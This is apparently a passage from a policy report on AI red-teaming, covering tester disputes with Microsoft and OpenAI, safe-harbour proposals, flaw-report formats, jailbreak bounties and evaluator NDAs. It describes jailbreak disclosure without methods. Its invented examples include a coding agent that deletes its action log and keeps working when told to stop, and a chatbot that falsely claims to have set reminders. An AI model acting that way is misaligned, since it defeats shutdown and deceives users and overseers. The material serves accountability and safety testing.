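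He raised the matter again in January 2024. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reported his claim that Microsoft's legal team had blocked his attempts to alert the public. He also took his concerns to the US Senate's Commerce Committee and to the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. On 6 March he wrote to Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and to Microsoft's board. He published his letter to Khan on LinkedIn, where he had deleted his earlier letter.

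The Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024) reported that Jones had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer, or at least to change the age rating so that parents would know it was for mature audiences. According to Jones, Microsoft refused to withdraw it. He asked its board for an independent investigation into whether the company was marketing unsafe products "without disclosing known risks to consumers, including children". By then his complaint covered what Microsoft told its customers as well as the bad pictures, and the commission polices misleading marketing.

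Jones's case also shows how two companies can each have a reason not to fix a flaw. He told the Associated Press that the "core issue" lay in DALL-E, but that people who made images through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results, because OpenAI and Microsoft added different safeguards to their products. Microsoft could therefore blame OpenAI's model, while OpenAI could see much less of a problem in its own product. If Jones was right about the safeguards, Microsoft could have prevented many of the images without waiting for a new model.

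Jones's claims were easier to check than Labenz's because the product was already on sale. According to Windows Central, CNBC journalists generated similar images with Copilot, which confirmed the flaw and showed that the tool was still producing such images three months after his first warning. Their test did not confirm what he said about the lawyers, which comes from his own letters.

Jones had not lost his job over his warnings by March 2024, when the press still described him as a Microsoft employee. As an employee, he may also have had legal protection that Labenz lacked. He had to take down his first public letter, and he spent a lot of time on the effort. But he had put on record with Microsoft's board and several public authorities that the company knew of the flaw, which could matter if a regulator ever asks about it.

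### The artists who opened access to Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora, which turns written descriptions into video, in February 2024. It did not release the tool to the public, but it gave a group of artists, designers and filmmakers early access in return for feedback. On 26 November, some of these volunteers shared their access with everyone to protest against what they considered exploitation (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

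The group called itself Sora PR Puppets. It built a page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and used its members' credentials to connect the page to OpenAI's system. Visitors could generate clips of up to ten seconds. The group had not copied the model, so the page stopped working as soon as someone cut the connection. Digital Trends reported that the page lasted about three hours and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face or OpenAI had ended it.

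In an open letter on the same page, the artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to treat them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They believed it was using them for "art washing", or using their names to help persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) quotes a passage in which they refused to be "unpaid R&D". More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024).

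Besides the lack of pay, the group objected to pressure to say only positive things about Sora, as TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* reported. The group also accused OpenAI of strictly controlling everything the testers generated and where they could show it, according to HackerNoon.

OpenAI rejected the accusations. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), it said hundreds of artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards. It also said that taking part was voluntary, that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool, and that artists only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves.

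This answers only part of the complaint. A voluntary programme can still depend on unpaid work, and OpenAI's own description of what the artists contributed suggests that their work had value. The duty of confidentiality also doesn't settle how much say the company had over criticism that revealed no secrets.

The artists were protesting the terms of testing, not disclosing a hazard. Labenz and Jones had each described a particular danger so that the developer could remove it or the public could avoid it. The artists' letter was about money, publicity and control, and it would have made the same sense if Sora had been perfectly safe. The artists also gave others access to a model that OpenAI was still testing and was not yet willing to release, which did not help anyone repair it.

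Their complaint is still relevant to safety. If OpenAI did press testers to stay positive, the programme would have been a poor source of warnings about dangerous flaws.

The protest drew worldwide attention within a day. OpenAI apparently responded by blocking all early users of Sora, including any who had not taken part and might have been in the middle of their own work.

### Which audiences acted, and how fast

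In all three cases, the company responded faster to the disclosure than to the underlying complaint. The Sora page stayed up for about three hours. Microsoft's lawyers acted against Jones's LinkedIn letter in the same month that he first warned the company, and OpenAI removed Labenz soon after he spoke to the board member. But the images Jones had complained about were still appearing after three months, and Labenz's spear-phishing example led to only a partial fix, after more than a year.

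Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. One manager can close an account in an afternoon, but engineers may need months to change how a model behaves, and people outside the company can't see that work. OpenAI may well have been preparing ChatGPT's better safeguards in the same weeks that its staff declined to tell Labenz anything. Even so, a tester deciding whether to go further should expect any penalty to come long before a remedy.

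The board member was the most powerful person Labenz could reach, but had not used the model and could only get information about it from the staff Labenz was complaining about. Jones had a similar problem, because Microsoft had sent him to OpenAI, which had no obligation to answer him. He made more progress with journalists, who could check his claims by typing the same words into the same product. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked Labenz's claims that way in 2022, because the model was still secret.

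Some GPT-4 testers avoided that difficulty by speaking after the launch. In March 2023 Aviv Ovadya of Harvard University, who had also been on the red team, called for more thorough testing in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023). In April Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, told the Financial Times that he had used the model to suggest a compound that could be used as a chemical weapon. OpenAI had already announced GPT-4 and published its own account of the risks, so they were not revealing that the model existed, but they could no longer influence the decision to release it.

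Three cases cannot show how often testers have such disputes. These three are known because the testers or the press made them public. Testers who gave up after an unanswered email are missing, as are those who quietly got what they wanted from a senior manager. Nobody knows how many cases are missing, or whether including them would make developers look better or worse.

Labenz's own dispute nearly stayed private. In the Cognitive Revolution episode he recorded two weeks after GPT-4's launch, he told listeners that he had sent his concerns to the red-team staff and to some of OpenAI's leaders, and that "eventually the program wound down". He did not mention contacting a board member or being removed from the program. Anyone listing the known disputes between OpenAI and its testers that summer would have had no reason to include him, and he might never have told the rest if Altman had not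 been dismissed.

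## 2024 and 2025: Safe harbours and flaw reports for testers without a contract

Labenz, Jones and the Sora artists all had some connection with the company whose model they tested. Many other testers have only an ordinary account, and its terms usually forbid the kind of questions that expose flaws. In 2024 researchers proposed that developers give these testers a safe harbour, a public promise not to punish good-faith testing. A year later they proposed a standard report that could go to every company whose model has the same flaw. Developers have since adopted parts of both ideas, mainly for conventional security bugs.

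### Why independent testers hold back

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues argued for a safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They pointed out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anyone who looked for one broke the terms of service and risked an unexplained ban or even a lawsuit.

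The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had already suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but one case was public. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the proposal, had reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. The company gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses that people might use to open a new account, so such suspensions can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars.

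The proposal had less evidence on lawsuits. It cited legal threats against conventional security researchers, and OpenAI's argument in a copyright case that The New York Times had hacked ChatGPT by investigating it. Neither example involves a developer suing someone for testing a model's safety. Still, few testers can risk finding out whether a company would enforce its terms. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

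Longpre and colleagues also described how testers adapt to these risks. Some study milder problems than the ones that worry them most, or wait for someone else to go first. Others share their findings only with close contacts. Many prefer to test Meta's Llama models, which they can download and run on their own computers, so they have no account to lose. These observations come from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out everyone who was too worried to start, so it cannot be used to measure how much testing the terms prevent.

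### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Under the proposal, developers would make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who tests in good faith and follows the developer's published rules. The developer would treat this testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

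A technical safe harbour protects a tester's account. The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise testers who follow the rules, and restores their access if it suspends them by mistake. It also agrees not to restrict research merely because the results may hurt the company.

A tester needs both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Suppose a nurse is checking whether a chatbot gives unsafe advice about medicines when a user pretends to be a doctor. Without a technical safe harbour, she may lose her account to an automatic filter before she finishes the study. Even if she finishes, the developer's lawyers may write to her when she publishes unless she also has a legal one.

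In return, testers would have to stay within the systems the developer has opened to testing, respect other users' privacy, promptly report what they find and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A developer can waive its own right to sue, but it can't excuse a crime. Making certain images is illegal in some countries whatever the purpose, so the proposal recommends that governments give clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, protect the people who do it.

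### Who decides what counts as good faith

Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research in early 2024, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This weakened the promise, because the company could read an embarrassing finding before deciding whether to protect the person who found it. Longpre and colleagues called removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They wanted good faith to be judged afterwards by comparing what the tester had done with published rules, in court if necessary.

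Disputes over accounts need to be resolved faster than courts can resolve them. One suggestion was to let universities and nonprofits decide who gets research access. Each would issue its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan already had a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data.

The other suggestion keeps the decision with the developer but adds an appeal. Testers would register their plans in advance, giving their institution, the sensitive topics and the timetable. If the developer's systems flagged a tester's account, staff would check the activity against the plan. A suspended tester could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

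Under the proposal, the safe harbour depends on what testers do, so a criminal could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher. Anyone who sells a jailbreak, harms users or publishes without giving notice breaks the rules and loses the protection, so the law deters them as much as before. The developer still has a duty to prevent misuse.

This addresses the worry about lawsuits well, because a court looks back at what someone did. It works less well for bans, since a developer that hesitates before closing a criminal's account may give him several more days of help. Registration reduces that risk, but it favours people backed by a university or a known organisation. In Longpre and colleagues' sketch, the developer may suspend an account with no registered plan and asks whether the tester belongs to a recognised institution, so a skilled hobbyist would gain little. The researchers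 wrote that counterarguments deserved more attention and that the trade-offs needed more data.

### What developers promised in 2024 and in 2026

None of the seven developers the proposal compared had a complete legal safe harbour for safety research. OpenAI came closest because in late January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its existing promise to academic research on model safety. Cohere had no safe harbour but allowed people to stress-test its models if they reported the results. Google, Inflection and Midjourney made no such promise. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to let users appeal against a ban. OpenAI did not reply when the researchers emailed to ask how its usage policy applied to research.

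By 2026 testers had more channels to choose from, but most still dealt with stolen data and hijacked accounts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks as an independent tester, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. This means they know the channels well, but they would also benefit from the changes they propose. The table below combines their account with the 2024 comparison and the developers' policies.

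| Developer | Early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security research and academic safety research | Invites security reports; takes jailbreaks that elicit help with biological and similar weapons through a bounty with an NDA |
| Anthropic | Safe harbour for security research, at its sole discretion | Same discretion for security research; separate routes for jailbreaks, one of which requires an NDA |
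| Google | No safe harbour | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its bounty; refers people to the reporting buttons in its products |
| Meta | Safe harbour for security research, at its sole discretion | Excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Not compared | Excludes jailbreaks from its bounty; gives an email address for them |

Some of the wording has changed little. In the 7 May 2026 version of its security bounty rules, for example, Anthropic promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It says it will generally presume good faith if people follow them. The rules put jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope but give an email address for reporting them. A tester who uses that address therefore can't be sure whether the promise not to sue covers the testing that produced the report.

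In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic and many other organisations, published a stronger text, a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action and exempts testers from some of its terms of service. The company also supports testers if a third party brings a claim over that research. The text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A tester who examines a shop's chatbot may therefore have no such promise from the developer of the underlying model, even if the shop has adopted the text.

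HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw the protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. These terms adopt the main demand of the 2024 proposal and conflict with the "sole determination" in Anthropic's rules, although Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform. But neither HackerOne's guide nor its announcement promises that testers will keep their accounts, so *Safe Harbor* is mainly a legal safe harbour. Companies can also adopt it without adding jailbreaks to what they want tested.

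### The request for an exemption from copyright law

Developers can choose whether to offer a safe harbour, so some researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office reviews possible exemptions every three years, and conventional security research already had one. AI testers feared that a developer might claim that its safeguards were digital locks and that a jailbreak bypassed them.

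Jonathan Weiss petitioned in June 2023 for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. By the time the Copyright Office considered the request, it covered research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group for security research, argued that testers were avoiding such work because they lacked the protection that security researchers had. It pointed to the many people who had signed a public letter on the subject. The NTIA, the agency that convened the 2016 disclosure survey, also supported the researchers. The Copyright Office is legally required to consult the NTIA but doesn't have to follow its advice.

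The government refused the exemption on 25 October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, accepted that trustworthy AI was important but concluded that the testers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Suzy Wilson, also of the Copyright Office, said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian of Congress, who has the final say, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

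Some supporters of the exemption found the Copyright Office's reasoning more useful than its decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argued that the Office had made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. If so, most testers who only type questions into a chatbot never needed the exemption, though someone who first got past a password or encryption to reach the model might still need it.

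Perlmutter's reasoning also shows why an exemption would have left the main problem in place. A developer controls its own service, so it can close a tester's account without relying on copyright law. The exemption also would not have affected a lawsuit for breach of contract. By then, three of the people behind the safe-harbour proposal had taken the matter to policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research. The next three-year review of section 1201 is due to finish in 2027.

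### A standard report for AI flaws

Protection from lawsuits does little good unless a tester's warning reaches an engineer who can understand it. Software security has long had a common format for reports, but it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI, such as a chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee therefore proposed the broader term "flaw" in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). They also argued that a problem with a machine-learning model has to meet a statistical standard, since one odd answer proves little.

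In March 2025, 34 people from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, turned this idea into a practical scheme in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that each report identifies the system and the time of testing, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the behaviour violates. Tags help the developer decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answer appears. The form fills in some fields automatically and leaves others optional.

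The report below is about an invented chatbot called Larch 2. The last row and the details of the app and country in the first row come from a later version of the form.

| Field | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| System | Larch 2, version of 3 June, free mobile app, used in Canada |
| Time | 9 June, 10:00 to 16:00 UTC |
| Description | The chatbot says it has set a reminder when it has not |
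| How to reproduce it | Start a new chat with no calendar connected. Ask for a reminder to water the plants at 6 p.m. Then open the reminders page, which is empty |
| Frequency | 40 of 200 new chats; 0 of 200 when a calendar was connected |
| Policy violated | The developer's public rule that the chatbot must not claim to have done things it has not done |
| Tags | Honesty; low severity; no known harm; of little use to criminals; may affect other apps that use Larch 2 |
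| Publication | Not public yet; the tester plans a blog post in 90 days |

Whether anyone takes the report seriously may depend on the frequency row, because an engineer who tried the request five times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The comparison with a connected calendar also suggests where to look for the cause. Because the tester cites the developer's own rule, staff can't easily dismiss the complaint as a matter of taste.

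Longpre and Appel also asked developers to replace the general email address many of them offered. They wanted a form that accepts anonymous reports and lets the tester follow the repair and answer questions about it. Developers would also publish a policy covering safety as well as security, with rules for testers and a promise not to hold anyone who follows them liable. Longpre and Appel said developers that already pay for security bugs should consider paying for safety flaws too.

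### One report for several developers

Many AI flaws affect more than one product. Developers train similar models on similar data, so a jailbreak that works on one often works on others. The usual practice of reporting to a single company is therefore risky. Suppose a tester tells one developer about a jailbreak that also works on two competitors' models. The developer fixes its own model within a month and lets her publish. Criminals can then use her article to attack the other two models.

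The 2025 paper proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to prevent this. It would pass each report to the affected developers, suppliers of training data, companies that build apps on the model, and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and handle requests for more time. CERT/CC does similar work for conventional software. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre described the existing alternatives as an email to the developer that disappears or a public shaming on social media, neither of which ensures a fix.

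Nobody had built the full centre by summer 2026, but some of the same researchers had built a tool that could do part of its work. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the tester had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said this was critical to deciding what to treat first.

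FLARE-AI users enter the information once. They first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept a report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other users answer six required questions and can fill in up to 30 fields. They can then download the report without giving their name, or choose organisations to send it to.

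FLARE-AI could save testers a lot of work, since reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. But when they released the tool on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried early versions with flaws they had already found, but nobody had measured whether the tool led to more reports or faster repairs. The team also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep the reports it produces.

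### When the developer does not answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in an xAI model. He wrote to the company's address for safety problems and attached screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, including redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. When he and Gleave described the case ten months later, he had received only an automatic reply.

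Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no suitable place at Google to report a jailbreak that works across many questions. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option lets a tester explain the method. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if Google is right about the repairs, it could confirm that a report has arrived and say who is dealing with it.

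Personal contacts give testers only limited help. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers, and Gleave knows people at others. He reports that they listen to him but dispute how serious his findings are, decide for themselves when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Both men have had to approach individual staff to get attention for a finding, which most independent testers can't do.

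Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers don't reply to testers because they fear liability. A written acknowledgement could later help an injured person prove that the developer knew of a danger. Legal scholars have described this incentive in general terms, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular unanswered email. A small or badly organised team would also leave emails unanswered.

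A tester who gets no answer can try a coordinator. CERT/CC and two other US bodies, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the nonprofit MITRE, have begun to handle AI flaws alongside conventional ones. While building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about these bodies. A coordinator can tell several developers at once but can't force any of them to change a model, and some safety flaws may fall outside its definition of a vulnerability.

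### What bounty programmes pay for and what they keep secret

Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders for some of the most serious jailbreaks, but only if the tester first agrees to confidentiality. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Testers apply to join, and those Anthropic accepts get free access to a model for this purpose. Anthropic uses an internal scoring guide to decide how much to pay for each finding.

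Every participant in Anthropic's programme signs an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's permission to discuss the questions, the safeguards, the models or any jailbreak they have found, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's bounty for biological risks has similar terms, under which "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" are confidential, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

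A developer has a good reason to demand silence about a jailbreak until it is fixed, but that reason weakens afterwards. If a tester reports a jailbreak in March and the developer fixes it in April, a ban on mentioning it in December mainly keeps the public from learning how often the safeguards fail. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

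The terms also make it harder to warn other developers. A participant whose jailbreak works on a competitor's model can't be sure that the NDA allows her to report it to that competitor. For conventional security bugs, by contrast, Anthropic says in its security rules that researchers are free to report similar problems to other organisations and that it will never try to stop them. In the same rules, it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it.

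In summer 2026, Anthropic also launched a programme without an NDA, inviting security researchers to report jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can take part and publish after agreeing a date with the company, and that participants may tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. It followed reports that the US government had suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of the model's cyber abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why these rules are looser than those for biology. Anthropic might answer that a leaked biological jailbreak could do harm that fixing the model later would not undo.

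An independent tester should therefore compare the terms before applying. If she wants the money and doesn't mind staying silent, an NDA-bound bounty may suit her. If she already has a finding she hopes to publish, she could lose the right to do so by joining the bounty first. If she instead sends it to the ordinary safety address, she gives up the reward and may not get a reply, but she doesn't sign away her right to speak.

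### How much to publish when no complete fix exists

A tester who is free to publish still has to decide how much to reveal. Publication deadlines are of little help, since a developer may never fully fix a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that testers disagreed about whether to warn the developer first and whether to release their findings, methods or exact prompts.

Publishing everything gives other researchers the best chance to check the result and build defences. This is easiest to justify when the flaw can do little harm, as with the false reminders from Larch 2, or when the method is already widely known, and hardest to justify for a working jailbreak that elicits help with weapons. Some people publish such jailbreaks anyway, to attract attention, to retaliate or to force a quick repair. The last reason resembles the old argument for full disclosure in software security,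 but it holds only if the developer can repair the model faster than criminals can use the information.

At the other extreme, a tester can announce only that a flaw exists. Users then know to be careful, and regulators know to ask questions. This suits a flaw so simple that any hint about the method would reveal how to exploit it. But outsiders can't check the claim, and the developer can deny it or call it minor without responding to any evidence.

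Testers can make a stronger case by publishing their results without the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do this when they write that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Readers learn that the problem is common and that simple, publicly known techniques were enough, but not which combinations worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty NDAs to allow this kind of summary once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Such summaries are most useful when the public needs to judge how reliable a safeguard is, though other researchers can't fully check the numbers.

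A tester can give the full details of the most dangerous findings to a small group, such as the affected developers, a government body and a few specialists who can confirm the result. This gets the information to people who can repair the models while keeping it from most of those who would abuse it. But it depends on whom the tester happens to know. Longpre and colleagues warned that when testers share results only with close contacts, others can't reproduce the work and the public learns of the danger late.

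Developers have a similar arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without those figures, a tester who tells one member about a flaw that also affects other members' models has no good way to judge whether the others will hear about it.

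## From 2025: What evaluators sign, and what they may publish

An independent tester can keep the right to publish by not joining any bounty that requires an NDA. Evaluation organisations rarely have that choice, because developers usually want a signed NDA before they share an unreleased model. For a long time, outsiders had to guess what these agreements contained. On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the organisations that test its models before release. It announced terms for embedded assessors a year later.

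### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, and their wording suggests they come from at least two agreements. Two passages (the supplier text) call the evaluator a "Supplier". Another (the researcher text) refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", and is more generous in places. An evaluator who signed one agreement may not have the rights in the other.

The supplier text lets evaluators use their work for research, teaching or academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Even an evaluator who has removed all confidential information from a report must therefore wait for approval. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and do not limit its grounds for refusing, although the full contracts might.

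The supplier text also defines confidential information broadly. Like most NDAs, it covers what the evaluator learns about the company's business, products and research, but it also covers the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. If a biologist tests an unreleased model and plots the results, both the model's answers and her chart are confidential. Her test questions probably remain hers if she can show that she had them before the job, because the definition excludes information the evaluator already held. It also excludes information that is public or that she lawfully got from someone else.

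The contract terms are also confidential, so an evaluator might need permission even to tell readers that OpenAI could veto the report. OpenAI eased this problem by publishing the excerpts.

OpenAI treats each version or snapshot of a model separately. A version counts as "non-public" if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. If OpenAI retrains the model before launch, the version the evaluator tested stays non-public, even though the public is using a closely related version.

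Under the researcher text, information generally stops being confidential two years after its disclosure, but a trade secret stays protected for as long as it remains one. A training method would usually qualify as a trade secret. It is less clear whether a failure rate would, and a court might have to decide. The researcher text also lets evaluators include results from a publicly available version in noncommercial research without asking OpenAI.

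Finally, the researcher text permits disclosures that a law or court order requires. The evaluator must make a diligent effort to limit the disclosure and keep it confidential, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. If a prosecutor subpoenas an evaluator's test logs, the evaluator can hand them over after taking those steps. The exception does not cover emailing the same logs to the prosecutor unasked, because no law requires that. None of the excerpts covers voluntary reports to a regulator, though the full contracts might, and some laws override an NDA whatever it contains.

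### A failure found in an early version

Suppose Fennel, an invented evaluation organisation, gets early access to a coding agent on 2 March. In 300 trials, Fennel tells the agent to stop working. In 45 of them, the agent deletes the record of its actions and carries on. Fennel reports this on 9 March. The developer retrains the agent, announces that it has dealt with the problem, and releases the new version on 23 March. Fennel has not tested that version, and the failure may remain. The table shows what Fennel could publish if its contract used OpenAI's wording.

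| Time | Supplier text | Researcher text |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Nothing without written approval | Nothing without written approval |
| Launch day | The 45 failures still need approval | The 45 failures still need approval; noncommercial results from the public version do not |
| Two years later | The 45 failures still need approval, as the excerpts give no time limit | The 45 failures, unless they count as a trade secret |
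| If the tested version is never released | Approval needed indefinitely | The same two-year wait and trade-secret exception |

On launch day, Fennel can open an ordinary account and rerun its 300 trials. The supplier text forbids using confidential information for anything except the contracted work, so a strict lawyer might object to a retest designed around the secret failure. OpenAI seems to be less strict, since it told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model independently.

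If the public version deletes its record in 9 of 300 trials, Fennel can publish the 3% rate. It can't add that the earlier rate was 15%, so readers won't learn that the developer knew about the failure before launch and only partly fixed it. If Fennel sees no failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the customary 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that receives 10,000 instructions to stop would ignore about 100 of them.

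The two-year limit is long for this industry. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a web page listing the evaluator's work, includes assessments of seven OpenAI releases between August 2025 and July 2026. By the time Fennel could publish the 45 failures, most customers would have moved on to a newer agent. A court might still use the figure to help decide what the developer had known.

If the developer cancels the agent's release, Fennel will have no public version to retest. Customers would not be at risk, but the developer's staff may keep using the agent internally. Fennel would then know about a danger that outsiders could not discover.

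### Why OpenAI reviews reports

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. Both are good reasons, since an evaluator who has read a model's reasoning traces could reveal a training technique without noticing, and one who had only a few days with the model may have misunderstood how to run it. OpenAI also points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the cybersecurity evaluator Irregular published after its review.

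But a developer does not need a veto to protect its secrets or correct errors. It could mark the secrets, send corrections and leave the rest to the evaluator. A veto also lets it delay a report until after the launch, or ask for gentler wording from an evaluator who would rather give up one sentence than the whole report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a growing literature arguing that evaluations are credible only if outsiders can examine models independently of developers. With a veto, a developer that already controls access to its models also controls publication.

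In June 2026 METR (2026) explained how OpenAI's behaviour differed from its legal rights. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on the GPT-5.6 Sol model, but the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. METR could also freely publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public.

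OpenAI could nevertheless have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. This mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, although it supported the arrangement as a way to try out third-party testing. METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not soften this report, but it doesn't cover reports that evaluators shortened or abandoned, which would leave little trace.

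### What other developers allow

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers how outside evaluators could publish their findings. The collected answers are self-reported and come from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, but not Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

xAI had not commissioned any outside tests before release, so it skipped the question. Zhipu selected four arrangements, ranging from publication without approval to publication by Zhipu itself after possible redactions. It also claimed to have promised to reproduce an independent report in full, which was the strongest commitment on offer. But Zhipu wrote that it "intended" to share its model with evaluators and would not name them, so outsiders can't check which terms applied to whom.

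OpenAI said that, for its o3 model, evaluators needed its approval before releasing results from the testing period. It sometimes printed excerpts from an evaluator's report in the system card and sometimes wrote its own summary. It showed evaluators these summaries before publication but kept "the final say" over the card. An evaluator who thinks the summary misstates a finding can object, but may need OpenAI's approval to publish a correction.

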